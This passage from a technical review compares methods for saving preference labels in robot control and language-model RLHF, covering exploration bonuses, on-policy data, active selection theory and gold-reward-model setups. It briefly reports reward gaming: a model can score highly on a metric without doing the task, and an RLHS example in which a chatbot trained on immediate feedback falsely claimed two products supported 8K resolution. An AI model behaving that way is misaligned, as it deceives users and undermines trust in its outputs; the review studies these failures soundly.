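On all seven tasks, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. The individual differences are uncertain, though. With 500 labels on Door Close, the 80% success rate has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what four successful runs and one failure would give. The team also tried three values of $\rho$ and reported the best, while leaving PEBBLE at its original settings. Still, the consistency across tasks is some evidence that RUNE saves labels.

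Three older exploration bonuses, which reward unfamiliar or unpredictable states, also helped PEBBLE, though less than RUNE did. That comparison counts simulated steps, so it is evidence of faster training, not of fewer labels. A later method in this line, *UBP2* (2026), plans a robot's movements using a score that combines expected return with uncertainty about the reward, the physics and the long-term value. It succeeded earlier than its baselines in most tasks.

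### Exploration bonuses for language models

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, added an exploration bonus to online DPO without using an ensemble. For each prompt $x_i$, the current model writes one response, the starting model writes another, $\tilde y_i$, and a labeller picks the better one. Their method, XPO, then minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}},$$

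with the DPO loss summed over all the labels so far. The extra term makes the starting model's responses less likely, whether or not they won, and so moves probability to other responses. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

The term comes from the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to act as if the best outcome consistent with the data were true. In DPO's formula for the reward, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value the KL-penalised objective can reach for that prompt. If a response's reward is held fixed, a lower probability for that response corresponds to a higher value of $\beta \log Z(x)$. Lowering the probability of $\tilde y_i$ therefore trains the model as if much better responses existed. When the model tries other responses, they either turn out to be better or receive labels that correct the mistake.

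Xie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in three rounds, with a preference model as the labeller. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges chat responses. The same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on these tests, which is more than either gain.

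They also write that XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly less preference data. The comparison is with a public model whose developers generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst, whereas XPO generated two. The public model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of XPO, and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, behind XPO. But DPO without the exploration bonus also generated only two responses and beat the public model on Arena-Hard, so the bonus was not needed to match that model on this test with fewer responses.

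Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative comparison in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Their method, SE-POPO, bases the bonus on predicted preferences instead of rewards and periodically replaces the model that writes the second response. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO in the same three-round setup. The table shows win rates on held-out prompts, judged by the reward model that supplied the labels.

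| Round | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the labels saved. After two rounds, SE-POPO reached a win rate that DPO would reach after about 2.3 rounds, if DPO improved steadily between its second and third. If all rounds were the same size, SE-POPO saved about 12% of the labels. The same calculation gives about 6% for XPO. Both savings are much smaller than the half that RUNE saved. The win rates also have no error margins.

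Response length could explain part of the gain. Lowering the probability of the comparison responses pushes the model towards longer responses, and both exploratory methods produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, SE-POPO still scored highest at 40.1%, followed by XPO at 38.2% and DPO at 36.1%. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, XPO had helped only the smallest model.

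Xie and colleagues took XPO's bonus from reinforcement learning theory, not from RUNE, which they do not cite. Two other groups published similar bonuses for DPO at almost the same time. RUNE's bonus measures disagreement among the reward models, so it shrinks wherever labels bring them into agreement. XPO's bonus instead pushes the model away from the starting model's responses, however well the labels cover them.

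### Does pretraining replace PEBBLE's exploration phase?

A pretrained language model needs PEBBLE's exploration phase less than an untrained robot does, because two responses the model gives to the same prompt are both readable and tend to differ in content. Like PEBBLE's exploration, pretraining uses no preference labels.

Varied responses are not enough if the best ones never appear among them. Xie and colleagues prove this for an artificial case with two possible responses, in which the starting model almost never writes the better one. For small $\beta$, there is a constant probability that online DPO stays well short of the best policy throughout the first

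$$\tfrac12 \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds of one label each. That is about 260 labels for $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. Online DPO can't learn that a response is good if it never samples it. The example is a worst case, and the result doesn't show how often real models are in this position. For ordinary chat, a good response is probably seldom so rare. It may be for a hard proof, which is the sort of case Xie and colleagues have in mind.

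The quality of the starting model also matters. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained several models in two rounds, either on their own responses or on responses from elsewhere. Llama-3 did better with its own responses in every setting. Phi-2, a smaller model, did slightly worse with its own, and Zephyr did better with its own only after a round on outside responses. The paper's explanation is that a model must learn general preferences from outside examples before comparisons between its own responses become useful. If so, pretraining can replace PEBBLE's exploration for a strong model, but only partly for a weak one.

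In the RUNE experiments, an exploration bonus during training helped robot agents even though they had already gone through an unsupervised exploration phase. By analogy, a bonus could help a language model despite its pretraining, which fits the small gains from XPO and SE-POPO. Researchers can't repeat PEBBLE's ablation, which removes pretraining, on a language model because there would be no model to fine-tune.

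### Asking about current behaviour

PEBBLE selects clips for labeling from everything the robot has done so far. Hu, Li and colleagues found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that this wastes labels. On a simple navigation task, the clips with the most ensemble disagreement often showed places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on such clips can make the reward model more accurate overall without improving the rewards the policy will learn from next.

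Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, picks pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half the policy's training data from these trajectories and crops every labelled pair into 20 shorter ones, much as SURF does. It needs no ensemble, which they note could be an advantage for reward models as large as language models.

With the same number of scripted labels, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE and SURF on six locomotion tasks, and it also did well on three manipulation tasks. QPA chose pairs at random from recent behaviour, while PEBBLE and SURF used ensemble disagreement to select pairs from old behaviour. The ablation suggests that recent pairs contributed to QPA's advantage. Adding them to PEBBLE helped, and combining them with more training on recent experience was essential to QPA's success. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the pairs came from the robot's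 whole history instead. These results are good evidence of label efficiency, but the learning curves don't show what percentage of labels QPA saved.

The language-model counterpart is to label the current model's own responses, which researchers call on-policy data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online training beats training on a fixed dataset. They tested several explanations and concluded that generating data from the current policy is the key. According to a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gap persisted across loss functions and larger models, and the offline policies were better at classifying which of two responses people would prefer but worse at writing good ones. The same split would explain why QPA's narrower labels help, since the policy doesn't need accuracy on old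 behaviour.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing current responses with each other can also save labels. Suppose two new responses have rewards 5 and 6 points above the starting model's response. They would beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and separating those rates reliably would take about 2,000 comparisons for each response. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough. Chen and colleagues use this kind of argument against always comparing with the starting model. In their ablation with DPO, the win rate after three rounds was 91.2% with pairs of current responses and 89.4% when one response in each pair came from the starting model. In Xie and colleagues' theory, however, taking both responses from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring when $\beta$ is small.

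### How many labels on-policy data saves

Most of these comparisons don't report how many labels on-policy data saves. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closest in *LIONs*. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on pairs from a mixture of six public datasets, then continued with pairs of the model's own responses. The chat score is the win rate against GPT-3.5 on a version of Arena-Hard, and OpenLLM is the average score on knowledge, maths and reasoning benchmarks.

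| Offline pairs | On-policy pairs | Chat score | OpenLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14.6 | 55.32 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 14.9 | 55.96 |

On the chat test, 20,000 pairs did almost as well as 100,000, which looks like a fivefold saving. On OpenLLM, the on-policy pairs made no difference.

But the fivefold figure undercounts the on-policy labels. For each prompt, Yu and colleagues had the model write five responses, and PairRM, an automatic judge, picked the best and the worst. A person comparing two responses at a time would need at least six comparisons to find both. The 10,000 on-policy pairs would therefore take at least 60,000 labels, which brings the total to at least 70,000 and reduces the saving from 80% to at most 30%. The saving would be larger if a person could rank all five responses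 at once.

The on-policy pairs also differ from the others in their prompts and their judge. The on-policy prompts were all general instructions from UltraFeedback, while nearly two-thirds of the offline pairs came from two older datasets of dialogues and Reddit summaries. Using prompts closer to the test could by itself have raised the chat score. The score also has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points on 500 questions. Yu and colleagues' table supports a modest saving at best.

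They also tried choosing 10,000 offline pairs from a larger set by length, quality or diversity. Only one of the five filters was competitive with random selection on both tests, and 100,000 random pairs beat all five. Even a successful filter would have saved training time but not labels, because people or models had already judged the pairs.

*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data worked best for maths and coding, while responses from other models worked better for open-ended requests such as creative writing and recommendations. Mixing the two consistently beat using either alone. In control, by contrast, mixing in older behaviour made QPA worse. The results probably differ because a robot's old clips are mostly worse versions of what it does now, while another language model's responses can contain good ideas that the current model would never produce.

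QPA and on-policy RLHF seem to have reached similar solutions to a mismatch between the labelled data and the current policy, though the mismatch had a different cause in each field. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy control methods never had it, and that it appeared when PEBBLE and its successors began storing old behaviour to save simulation time. In language models, it came from training on datasets that other models had written. Asghari and colleagues' online arm also tests on-policy data, but they don't state how many labels it saved by itself.

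### Reusing stored experience

PEBBLE's reuse of old movements mainly saves simulated steps, and it saves labels only indirectly, by speeding up the policy's learning between sessions.

Language-model training already reuses its labels. In online DPO, as Xie and colleagues describe it, each round fits the model to all the comparisons collected so far. There is less to gain from reusing unlabelled responses. A robot must move through every step of an episode to produce new behaviour, whereas a language model can write new responses to stored prompts at any time, and a reward model can score them, which takes computing but no new human labels.

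Off-policy RLHF trains the model on responses generated by an earlier version of it. In one form, asynchronous RLHF, some processors generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model while others train the current one, so the processors spend less time idle. This saves computing time, but it saves labels only if the model also reaches the same quality with fewer of them. None of the language experiments described so far measures this.

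Reusing old responses also requires a correction that becomes unreliable for long text. The textbook method, importance sampling, weights each response by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. If the current model makes each token of a 200-token response 2% more likely, the weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. A few responses can then dominate an update. Chen and colleagues tried importance sampling to compute SE-POPO's full bonus from stored responses, and it performed very poorly. PEBBLE avoids such weights because its off-policy algorithm learns a value for each action in each state, which it can do from old data.

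Relabelling and asynchronous RLHF both draw on off-policy reinforcement learning. Of the control techniques covered here, reusing stored experience has the weakest case for saving labels with language models, because it addresses a shortage of fresh behaviour that is much less severe for text.

### Reward models with a head start

Few-shot preference learning uses labels from earlier tasks to find initial weights for a robot's reward model. The weights are chosen so that a handful of new labels is enough to adapt the model to a new task. For instance, a model trained on many door-opening and drawer-opening tasks should need few labels for window opening. The saving applies only to the new task, and a fair count would divide the earlier labels among all the tasks that benefit from them.

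Meta-Reward-Net, a control method from 2022, has a similar name but uses no data from other tasks. It trains the agent's value estimates on the current reward model, checks whether those estimates predict the teacher's labels, and adjusts the reward model accordingly. The labels therefore correct the reward model based on both its own predictions and its effect on the agent.

For language models, the natural counterpart to few-shot learning is a reward model that trains first on many preference datasets and then on a few labels for a new purpose. The LIONs experiments resemble this, since the model learned from a mixture of six datasets before it received on-policy labels. But every on-policy run began from the same checkpoint, so the experiments can't show how many labels the mixture saved. In the earlier result, better-chosen Reddit labels improved a reward model on news articles, which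 shows that preferences can carry over between kinds of text. That work also lacked a comparison against starting from scratch.

A language version of Meta-Reward-Net would fine-tune a model against the current reward model, test whether the fine-tuned model's implicit rewards predict human labels, and use the errors to correct the reward model. Each correction would require at least part of another fine-tuning run, so the method would use more computation to save labels. None of the language experiments described so far tests this tradeoff.

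## Why active selection helps in some settings and not in others

Active selection can save labels only if some comparisons are more informative for the reward model than others. For a simple kind of reward model, a formula gives the informativeness of each comparison and explains some of the conflicting results. The other conflicts depend on details of the experiments, several of which changed together.

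### The information in one label

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. A frozen language model computes the features $\phi(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\theta$ holds the weights to be learned. For two responses to the same prompt, let $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler prefers $y_1$ with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$.

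Let the label $\ell$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-probability of the label is $\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ simplifies to $(\ell - p)\,z$. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about unknown weights, is the average of this gradient times its own transpose:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-p)^2\big]\, z z^\top = p(1-p)\, z z^\top.$$

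If two comparisons have the same feature difference $z$, the information they provide differs only through the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$, so the comparison at $p = 0.5$ provides about 5.3 times as much information.

Toss-ups are useful when the two responses differ a lot but their merits cancel out. The earlier warning that toss-ups waste labels applies to pairs that are close because the responses say nearly the same thing. Such pairs have a short $z$, and information grows with the square of its length. If $z$ is a tenth as long, a toss-up carries $0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$, a nineteenth of what the one-sided pair carries.

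Extra label noise can also make a toss-up less informative than a one-sided pair. If a labeller flips a share $e$ of their answers at random, the information in a toss-up is multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$. With 40% of answers flipped, it falls from 0.25 to 0.01, below the 0.0475 of a one-sided pair with reliable labels.

Information from different labels adds up to a matrix,

$$H = \lambda I_d + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

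where $I_d$ is the identity matrix for $d$ features and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $H$ invertible. The remaining uncertainty about a pair's reward difference is proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. Repeating a comparison brings diminishing returns. The second label roughly halves the variance of the estimated difference, while the 101st reduces it by only 1%.

### When candidates are equally informative

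If all candidates have similar feature differences and a $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the least informative one still provides 84% as much information as one with $p = 0.5$, so choosing by $p$ saves at most 16% of the labels.

Gleave and Irving's summaries were probably close to this case. Their well-calibrated 417M model agreed with people on 61.8% of test pairs, so its average confidence must also have been about 62%. The mean of $p(1-p)$ was then between 76% and 94% of its maximum, depending on how confidence varied across pairs. By the model's own estimates, selecting only pairs with $p = 0.5$ would have saved 6 to 24% of the labels, and five runs could easily have been too few to detect a saving near 6%. Larger savings would have had to come from $z$, by selecting pairs that differed in ways the earlier labels had not covered. This fits Melo and colleagues' finding that selecting by disagreement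 saved labels on TL;DR only when combined with prompt diversity.

A control experiment shows the opposite case, where a few pairs carry most of the information. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, using synthetic labels and assuming that the reward is linear in known features. Their algorithm collects a batch of trajectory pairs before asking for any labels. It then picks pairs to label by D-optimal design and stops once the determinant of the design matrix (a version of $H$ without the $p(1-p)$ factors) reaches the value it would have if every pair in the batch were labelled once. If all pairs are equally informative, the algorithm has little chance to stop early.

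Over ten runs, the algorithm with active selection used significantly fewer labels than the same algorithm without it and reached the highest reward. But the version without selection used labels for every pair in the batch, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues did not test whether a random half would have been enough. They also cite a proof that every algorithm needs many labels in the worst case, so savings like theirs depend on the problem. Clarke found no significant gain from selection on another version of the same task.

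### When random prompts miss something rare

Random choice fails badly when an important kind of comparison is rare. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves this using an example with $N$ prompts, two responses to each and two features. The feature difference is $(1, 0)$ on $N-1$ ordinary prompts and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on one unusual prompt. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the first response is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

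With far fewer than $N$ labels, random selection will probably miss the unusual prompt. The ordinary prompts give no information about the second weight, so the best-fitting weights of length $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. On the unusual prompt, the wrong response scores $\alpha/2$ higher under these weights. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so the labeller makes one mistake in $N$ answers. The probability of failure with $T$ labels is then at least $1 - 2T/N$, which is 98% for 10,000 prompts and 100 labels.

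Their algorithm, APO, fits the weights to the labels collected so far, computes $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ for every available pair of responses to every prompt, and requests a label for the pair with the highest value. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the unusual prompt has the highest value, so APO selects it next. Two correct labels are then enough, because the best-fitting weights point along the sum of the two feature differences, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which is exactly the true direction.

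The theorem is about a policy's performance on its worst prompt. With 10,000 prompts, the random learner is wrong on only one, too few to show up in an ordinary win rate. The result is therefore a good argument for active selection when rare requests matter a lot, but a weak one when the goal is better answers on average.

Das and colleagues also prove that APO's worst-prompt loss shrinks roughly as $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $T$ is the number of labels and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. The proof assumes bounded weights, a reward that is linear in known, fixed features, and labels that follow Bradley-Terry. In the example above, $\kappa$ is about $N^2$, so the guarantee is largely uninformative until $T$ is also around $N^2$. With that many labels, random choice would already have found the unusual prompt many times. APO's advantage in the example therefore follows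 from the direct calculation, not from the general guarantee.

In the first of two language experiments, GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier determined the labels. A reward model trained on 5% of the 5,000 pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, the policy based on 10% chosen by APO won 60 to 40 against the policy based on a random 40%.

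The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. APO again won 60 to 40, with 2,000 labels for each method. But Das and colleagues had deliberately made the training pool harder than the available data. They raised the share of pairs with nearly equal rewards, according to a separate reward model, from 43% to 56%, and cut the share of the easiest pairs from 19% to 12.5%. They say random selection is more likely to do badly in such a pool. The saving on the original mixture could be smaller.

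The version of APO in these experiments leaves out the $p(1-p)$ factor and scores all pairs once per batch, so a batch can fill with near-duplicates. For a given number of labels, accuracy was higher with 20 batches than with 5. This may be because smaller batches contained fewer near-duplicates, but more batches also meant more training.

### A guarantee that depends on the problem

Zhao and Jun replace the worst-case guarantee with one that reflects how hard a particular set of comparisons is. The goal is to predict the better response correctly for every pair. If pair $z$ receives a share $w_z$ of the labels, the difficulty is

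$$\rho^* = \min_{w} \max_{z} \frac{z^\top H_w^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}, \qquad H_w = \sum_z w_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, z z^\top,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights. The numerator is the variance of a pair's estimated reward difference, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. A pair with a clear winner can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty. The number of labels their algorithm needs grows in proportion to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of a first rough estimate.

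They also prove a lower limit for any equally reliable method. $\rho^*$ is at most 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in that limit if no true reward difference exceeds 2, and at most 19 times if differences can reach 5.

One of their examples shows where the saving comes from. There are $d$ pairs, and a label on one gives no information about the others. The true reward difference is 1 for all but one pair, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. APO spreads its labels almost evenly, much as random choice would, and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule, which subtracts the estimated difference from the uncertainty, stops labeling a pair once its winner is clear and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constants and logarithms, their rule needs 200 labels and APO needs 10,000.

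But half of those 200 labels go to a pair on which the better response wins only 52.5% of the time. A developer who would accept either response could leave that pair undecided. The remaining pairs are all alike, so no selection rule would then beat random choice by much. The saving therefore depends on both the data and what the developer wants the reward model to do.

In a synthetic test, 40 of 100 pairs were close, and all 40 differed along a single shared direction. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with predictions nearest 50%, used most of its labels on those 40 and learned little about the other directions. It did much worse than random selection.

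The proof of the guarantee requires labels whose choice did not depend on earlier answers, so after choosing all its pairs, the algorithm has to collect a new set of labels for them. The simpler rule avoids this extra labeling but has no general guarantee.

### What fine-tuning breaks

All these results treat $\phi$ as fixed. When developers fine-tune the whole network, the features change with every update, so $z$ changes even for pairs that already have labels. A matrix built from the old features then no longer describes what the model has learned. Zhao and Jun froze their language model partly to avoid this problem.

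The proofs also assume that some set of weights reproduces people's preferences exactly, apart from noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model. That assumption fails when labellers have different tastes. The candidate responses also change during online training, because the policy keeps generating new ones.

A frozen model can still have too many features for the number of labels. With 2,000 features and 200 labels, most directions have no data, so the constant $\lambda$ determines most of $H$. A rule based on $H$ will favour unusual feature differences whether or not those features affect preferences. The formulas are still useful for designing rules, but none of these guarantees covers a fully fine-tuned network.

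### Five explanations and the cases

Researchers have offered or implied five explanations for the conflicting results: strong pretrained models, ensemble members that are too similar, uneven label noise, fixed pools of comparisons and weak baselines. The table covers experiments that compared selected pairs with random ones under the same or nearly the same training. "Fresh" candidates are those the policy generates during the experiment.

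| Study | What the rule favours | Result | Pretrained | Labels | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Disagreement between separate models | Mixed | No | Scripted | Fresh |
| Gleave and Irving | Disagreement between fine-tuned copies | No gain | Yes | Human | Fixed |
| Melo and colleagues | Disagreement between heads on one model | No gain on TL;DR, some on news | Yes | Human | Fixed |
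| Melo and colleagues | Disagreement and prompt diversity | Gain | Yes | Human | Fixed |
| Zhao and Jun | Uncertainty minus estimated difference | Gain | Yes | Human | Fixed |
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | Uncertainty from features | Gain | Yes | Simulated | Fixed |
| Lin and colleagues | Uncertainty from gradients | Gain in most tests | Yes | Simulated | Fresh |
| Oh and colleagues | Response entropy, then largest reward gap | No reliable gain | Yes | Simulated | Fresh |
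| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Favourites of two random heads | Gain | Yes | Simulated | Fresh |
| Liu and colleagues | Disagreement about a promising response | Gain | Yes | Simulated | Fresh |
| Asghari and colleagues | Disagreement between 100 heads | Gain | Yes | Simulated | Fresh |

**Strong pretrained models.** Every gain in the table comes from an experiment with a pretrained model, so pretraining does not rule out a benefit from active selection. It could still reduce the number of labels that any method needs. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that the squared error of a linear reward model with $n$ labels scales as $d/n$ in general. If only $k$ of the $d$ features matter, the best possible scaling is $k\log(d/k)/n$. With 20 relevant features out of 2,000, the numerator falls from 2,000 to about 92. If pretraining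 produces features like these, random selection needs far fewer labels, provided that the fitting method exploits the sparsity.

Needing fewer labels overall doesn't necessarily reduce the percentage that active selection saves. Melo and colleagues' label saving on TL;DR stayed at about a third when they moved from 7 to 140 billion parameters. In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, the largest-gap rule lost its advantage on bigger models. A strong starting model seems to remove the benefit of some selection rules but not others.

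Active selection may fail when ensemble members that share pretraining are too similar for their disagreement to track their error well. In Gleave and Irving's test, disagreement had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.36 with the ensemble's actual error. Roughly, if both quantities are normally distributed, a perfect rule choosing from 16 candidates would find a pair whose error is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, while their ensemble would find one only 0.4 to 0.6 above. Poor error estimates can therefore remove most of the benefit of active selection. Shared pretraining does not always have this effect, since Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues succeeded with heads on a single model. This explanation also can't apply to Oh and colleagues, who used no ensemble.

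**Uneven label noise.** Noise can make the most uncertain pairs the least useful, but two of the rules in the table still reduced the number of human labels needed. Clean data does not guarantee a gain either, as the scripted labels in the 2017 control experiments show. In Gleave and Irving's correlation test, the labels came from a reward model's predicted probabilities, so the noise had exactly the form that the ensemble assumed, yet disagreement still predicted error poorly. The amount of noise may have been a problem, but a mismatch between human errors and the Bradley-Terry formula cannot explain that result.

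Across all selection rules, whether the candidate responses come from a fixed pool or are freshly generated does not predict the result. Three rules gained on fixed pools, and Oh and colleagues found no reliable gain with fresh responses. The source does predict the result among the language-model experiments that relied on ensemble disagreement without a diversity term. The two with fixed pools found little or no gain, while those with fresh responses found gains. But both fixed-pool experiments used human labels and all the fresh-response ones used a simulated labeller, so either difference could explain the results.

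**Weak baselines** can exaggerate a saving, as in the tenfold comparison with offline training or in Das and colleagues' reweighted pool. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts. Weak baselines are less useful for explaining why only some experiments found a gain, because the baseline in every row of the table is random selection.

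### One rule, two opposite results

The most informative comparison is between Gleave and Irving (2022) and Asghari and colleagues (2026). Both studies chose which data to label by measuring disagreement within an ensemble built from one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from this method, while Asghari and colleagues found a large one.

Pretraining alone can't explain why active selection helped in the 2026 experiment but not in the earlier one. The 2026 model was more than 20 times larger and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so if a strong starting model made selection pointless, selection should have failed in the later experiment. A weak baseline can't explain the result either, or at least not its direction, because the 2026 experiment included an online arm with random pairs.

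Similarity between ensemble members may still explain poor estimates when the members share a pretrained model and nothing keeps them different, but sharing the model is not enough by itself. The 2026 paper used 100 heads, each with a fixed random part meant to keep them different. Gleave and Irving had suggested hypermodels, which imitate a huge ensemble with little compute, and the lead developer of that technique, Vikranth Dwaracherla, later co-wrote the 2026 paper. Asghari and colleagues report no test without the random parts, so the contribution of those parts is unknown.

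The source of the candidates also remains a plausible explanation, partly because the two rules selected different things. Gleave and Irving's rule selected from existing comparisons, which were nearly always about different Reddit posts. The 2026 rule selected which two of 16 responses to compare for each prompt it was given. Because it didn't select the prompts, its gain can't come from finding rare ones, which is the advantage that Das and colleagues prove.

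Active selection could save labels by avoiding pairs of near-identical outputs, since comparing them gives almost no information. If half of randomly chosen pairs were near-identical, avoiding them would halve the number of labels needed. The 2020 summary dataset included outputs from several models, so it probably had fewer such pairs.

The effect of label noise is harder to judge. People labelled the summaries, while a simulator with Bradley-Terry noise labelled the 2026 responses. The correlation test suggests that simulated labels alone would not have fixed the 2022 ensemble, but Gleave and Irving did not repeat the selection experiment with simulated labels.

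Several other differences make a firm conclusion impossible:

| | Gleave and Irving | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 417 million | 9 billion |
| Task | Summaries | Writing, coding, maths and other requests |
| Choice for each label | Best of 16 comparisons | Best of 120 pairs of responses |
| Number of labels | 4,096 | Just under 20,000 for the main result |
| What the labels trained | Reward model | Reward model and policy |
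| Measure | Agreement with people | Win rate according to the simulator |
| Repeated runs | Five | None mentioned |

Liu and colleagues' experiments make two of these differences, task and model size, less likely to matter. They also used TL;DR summarisation, and choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice even though their smallest policy had 1 billion parameters rather than 9 billion. However, as in the 2026 experiment, the current policy generated the responses and a program labelled them.

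## Experiments that would test transfer

No experiment described so far tested the same set of selection rules on both control tasks and a language model. Researchers would need to build little for such a test, because settings that mix features of the two domains already exist.

| Setting | Shared with control | Shared with chat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task with a pretrained policy | Physics, long episodes, true reward | Useful starting policy | Narrow range of behaviour |
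| Short text task with a known reward | True reward, free labels | Text, pretrained model | The reward is easy to exploit |
| Multi-turn text game | True reward, many steps per episode | Text, pretrained model | Winning is not the same as being helpful |
| Gold reward model | One known function gives labels and scores | Open-ended prompts | The gold model has faults of its own |
| Simulated annotators | Cheap, repeatable labels | Open-ended prompts, noisy labels | Their tastes differ from people's |
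| Fresh human labels | Little | Labels from real people | Cost |

### Tasks with a known reward

Short text tasks need the fewest resources. The film-review task in Muldrew et al. and Das et al. requires only GPT-2, a few thousand prompts and a sentiment classifier whose score serves as the true reward. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu et al. collected text tasks scored by automated metrics into a benchmark called GRUE. They warn that such metrics are noisy and that a model can earn a top score without doing what the task was meant to test. For instance, a sentiment classifier may score a string of compliments as highly as a review.

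Text games, like control tasks but unlike single-response chat, involve a sequence of moves. In Twenty Questions, for example, a model asks up to 20 questions to find an answer. A label comparing two games covers many moves, so the reward model has to learn which ones mattered, as it does with the steps in a clip of a walker. A program can check whether the model found the answer, so labels don't require human raters, but every game takes computing time because the model has to write each turn and a second model may have to answer.

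*RLHS* (2025) uses a task that falls between a game and a chat. Llama-3.1-70B plays a customer who consults a chatbot, makes a decision and then gives feedback. In one example, a Llama-2-7B model trained on the customer's immediate feedback claimed that two products supported 8K resolution when neither did. Because the researcher knows the products' true features, they can catch a lie that the customer missed.

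Alfano and colleagues' simulated ant is a good test case for control that starts from a pretrained policy, because it trains quickly enough to repeat the experiment many times. Jelley and colleagues' game agent is more like a chatbot but takes far longer to train.

### Gold reward models and the value of another label

In the gold-model setup, a reward model replaces the human. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion, and 100,000 comparisons of responses to general instructions, holding out a tenth of the comparisons. To check whether the smallest datasets failed for lack of training steps, they trained four times over the same labels. This did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many labels raised it substantially.

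*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Recent versions have made the size difference larger. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 varied prompts. A university group could run the smaller setup in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which trains policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters and uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model. These setups require no payment for labels unless a commercial model provides them.

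Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. With $M$ labels, the best gold score that a policy reaches before over-optimisation sets in is roughly

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The argument behind it treats responses as random draws whose quality follows a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons, a labeller can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and find the best one. The expected quality of the best of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, so each further label adds less.

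For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten models, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The curve is very flat under either of the first two. By the formula, going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels brings only 11% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. A selection rule that halved the number of labels needed would therefore raise the score only slightly, and a small experiment would probably miss the difference.

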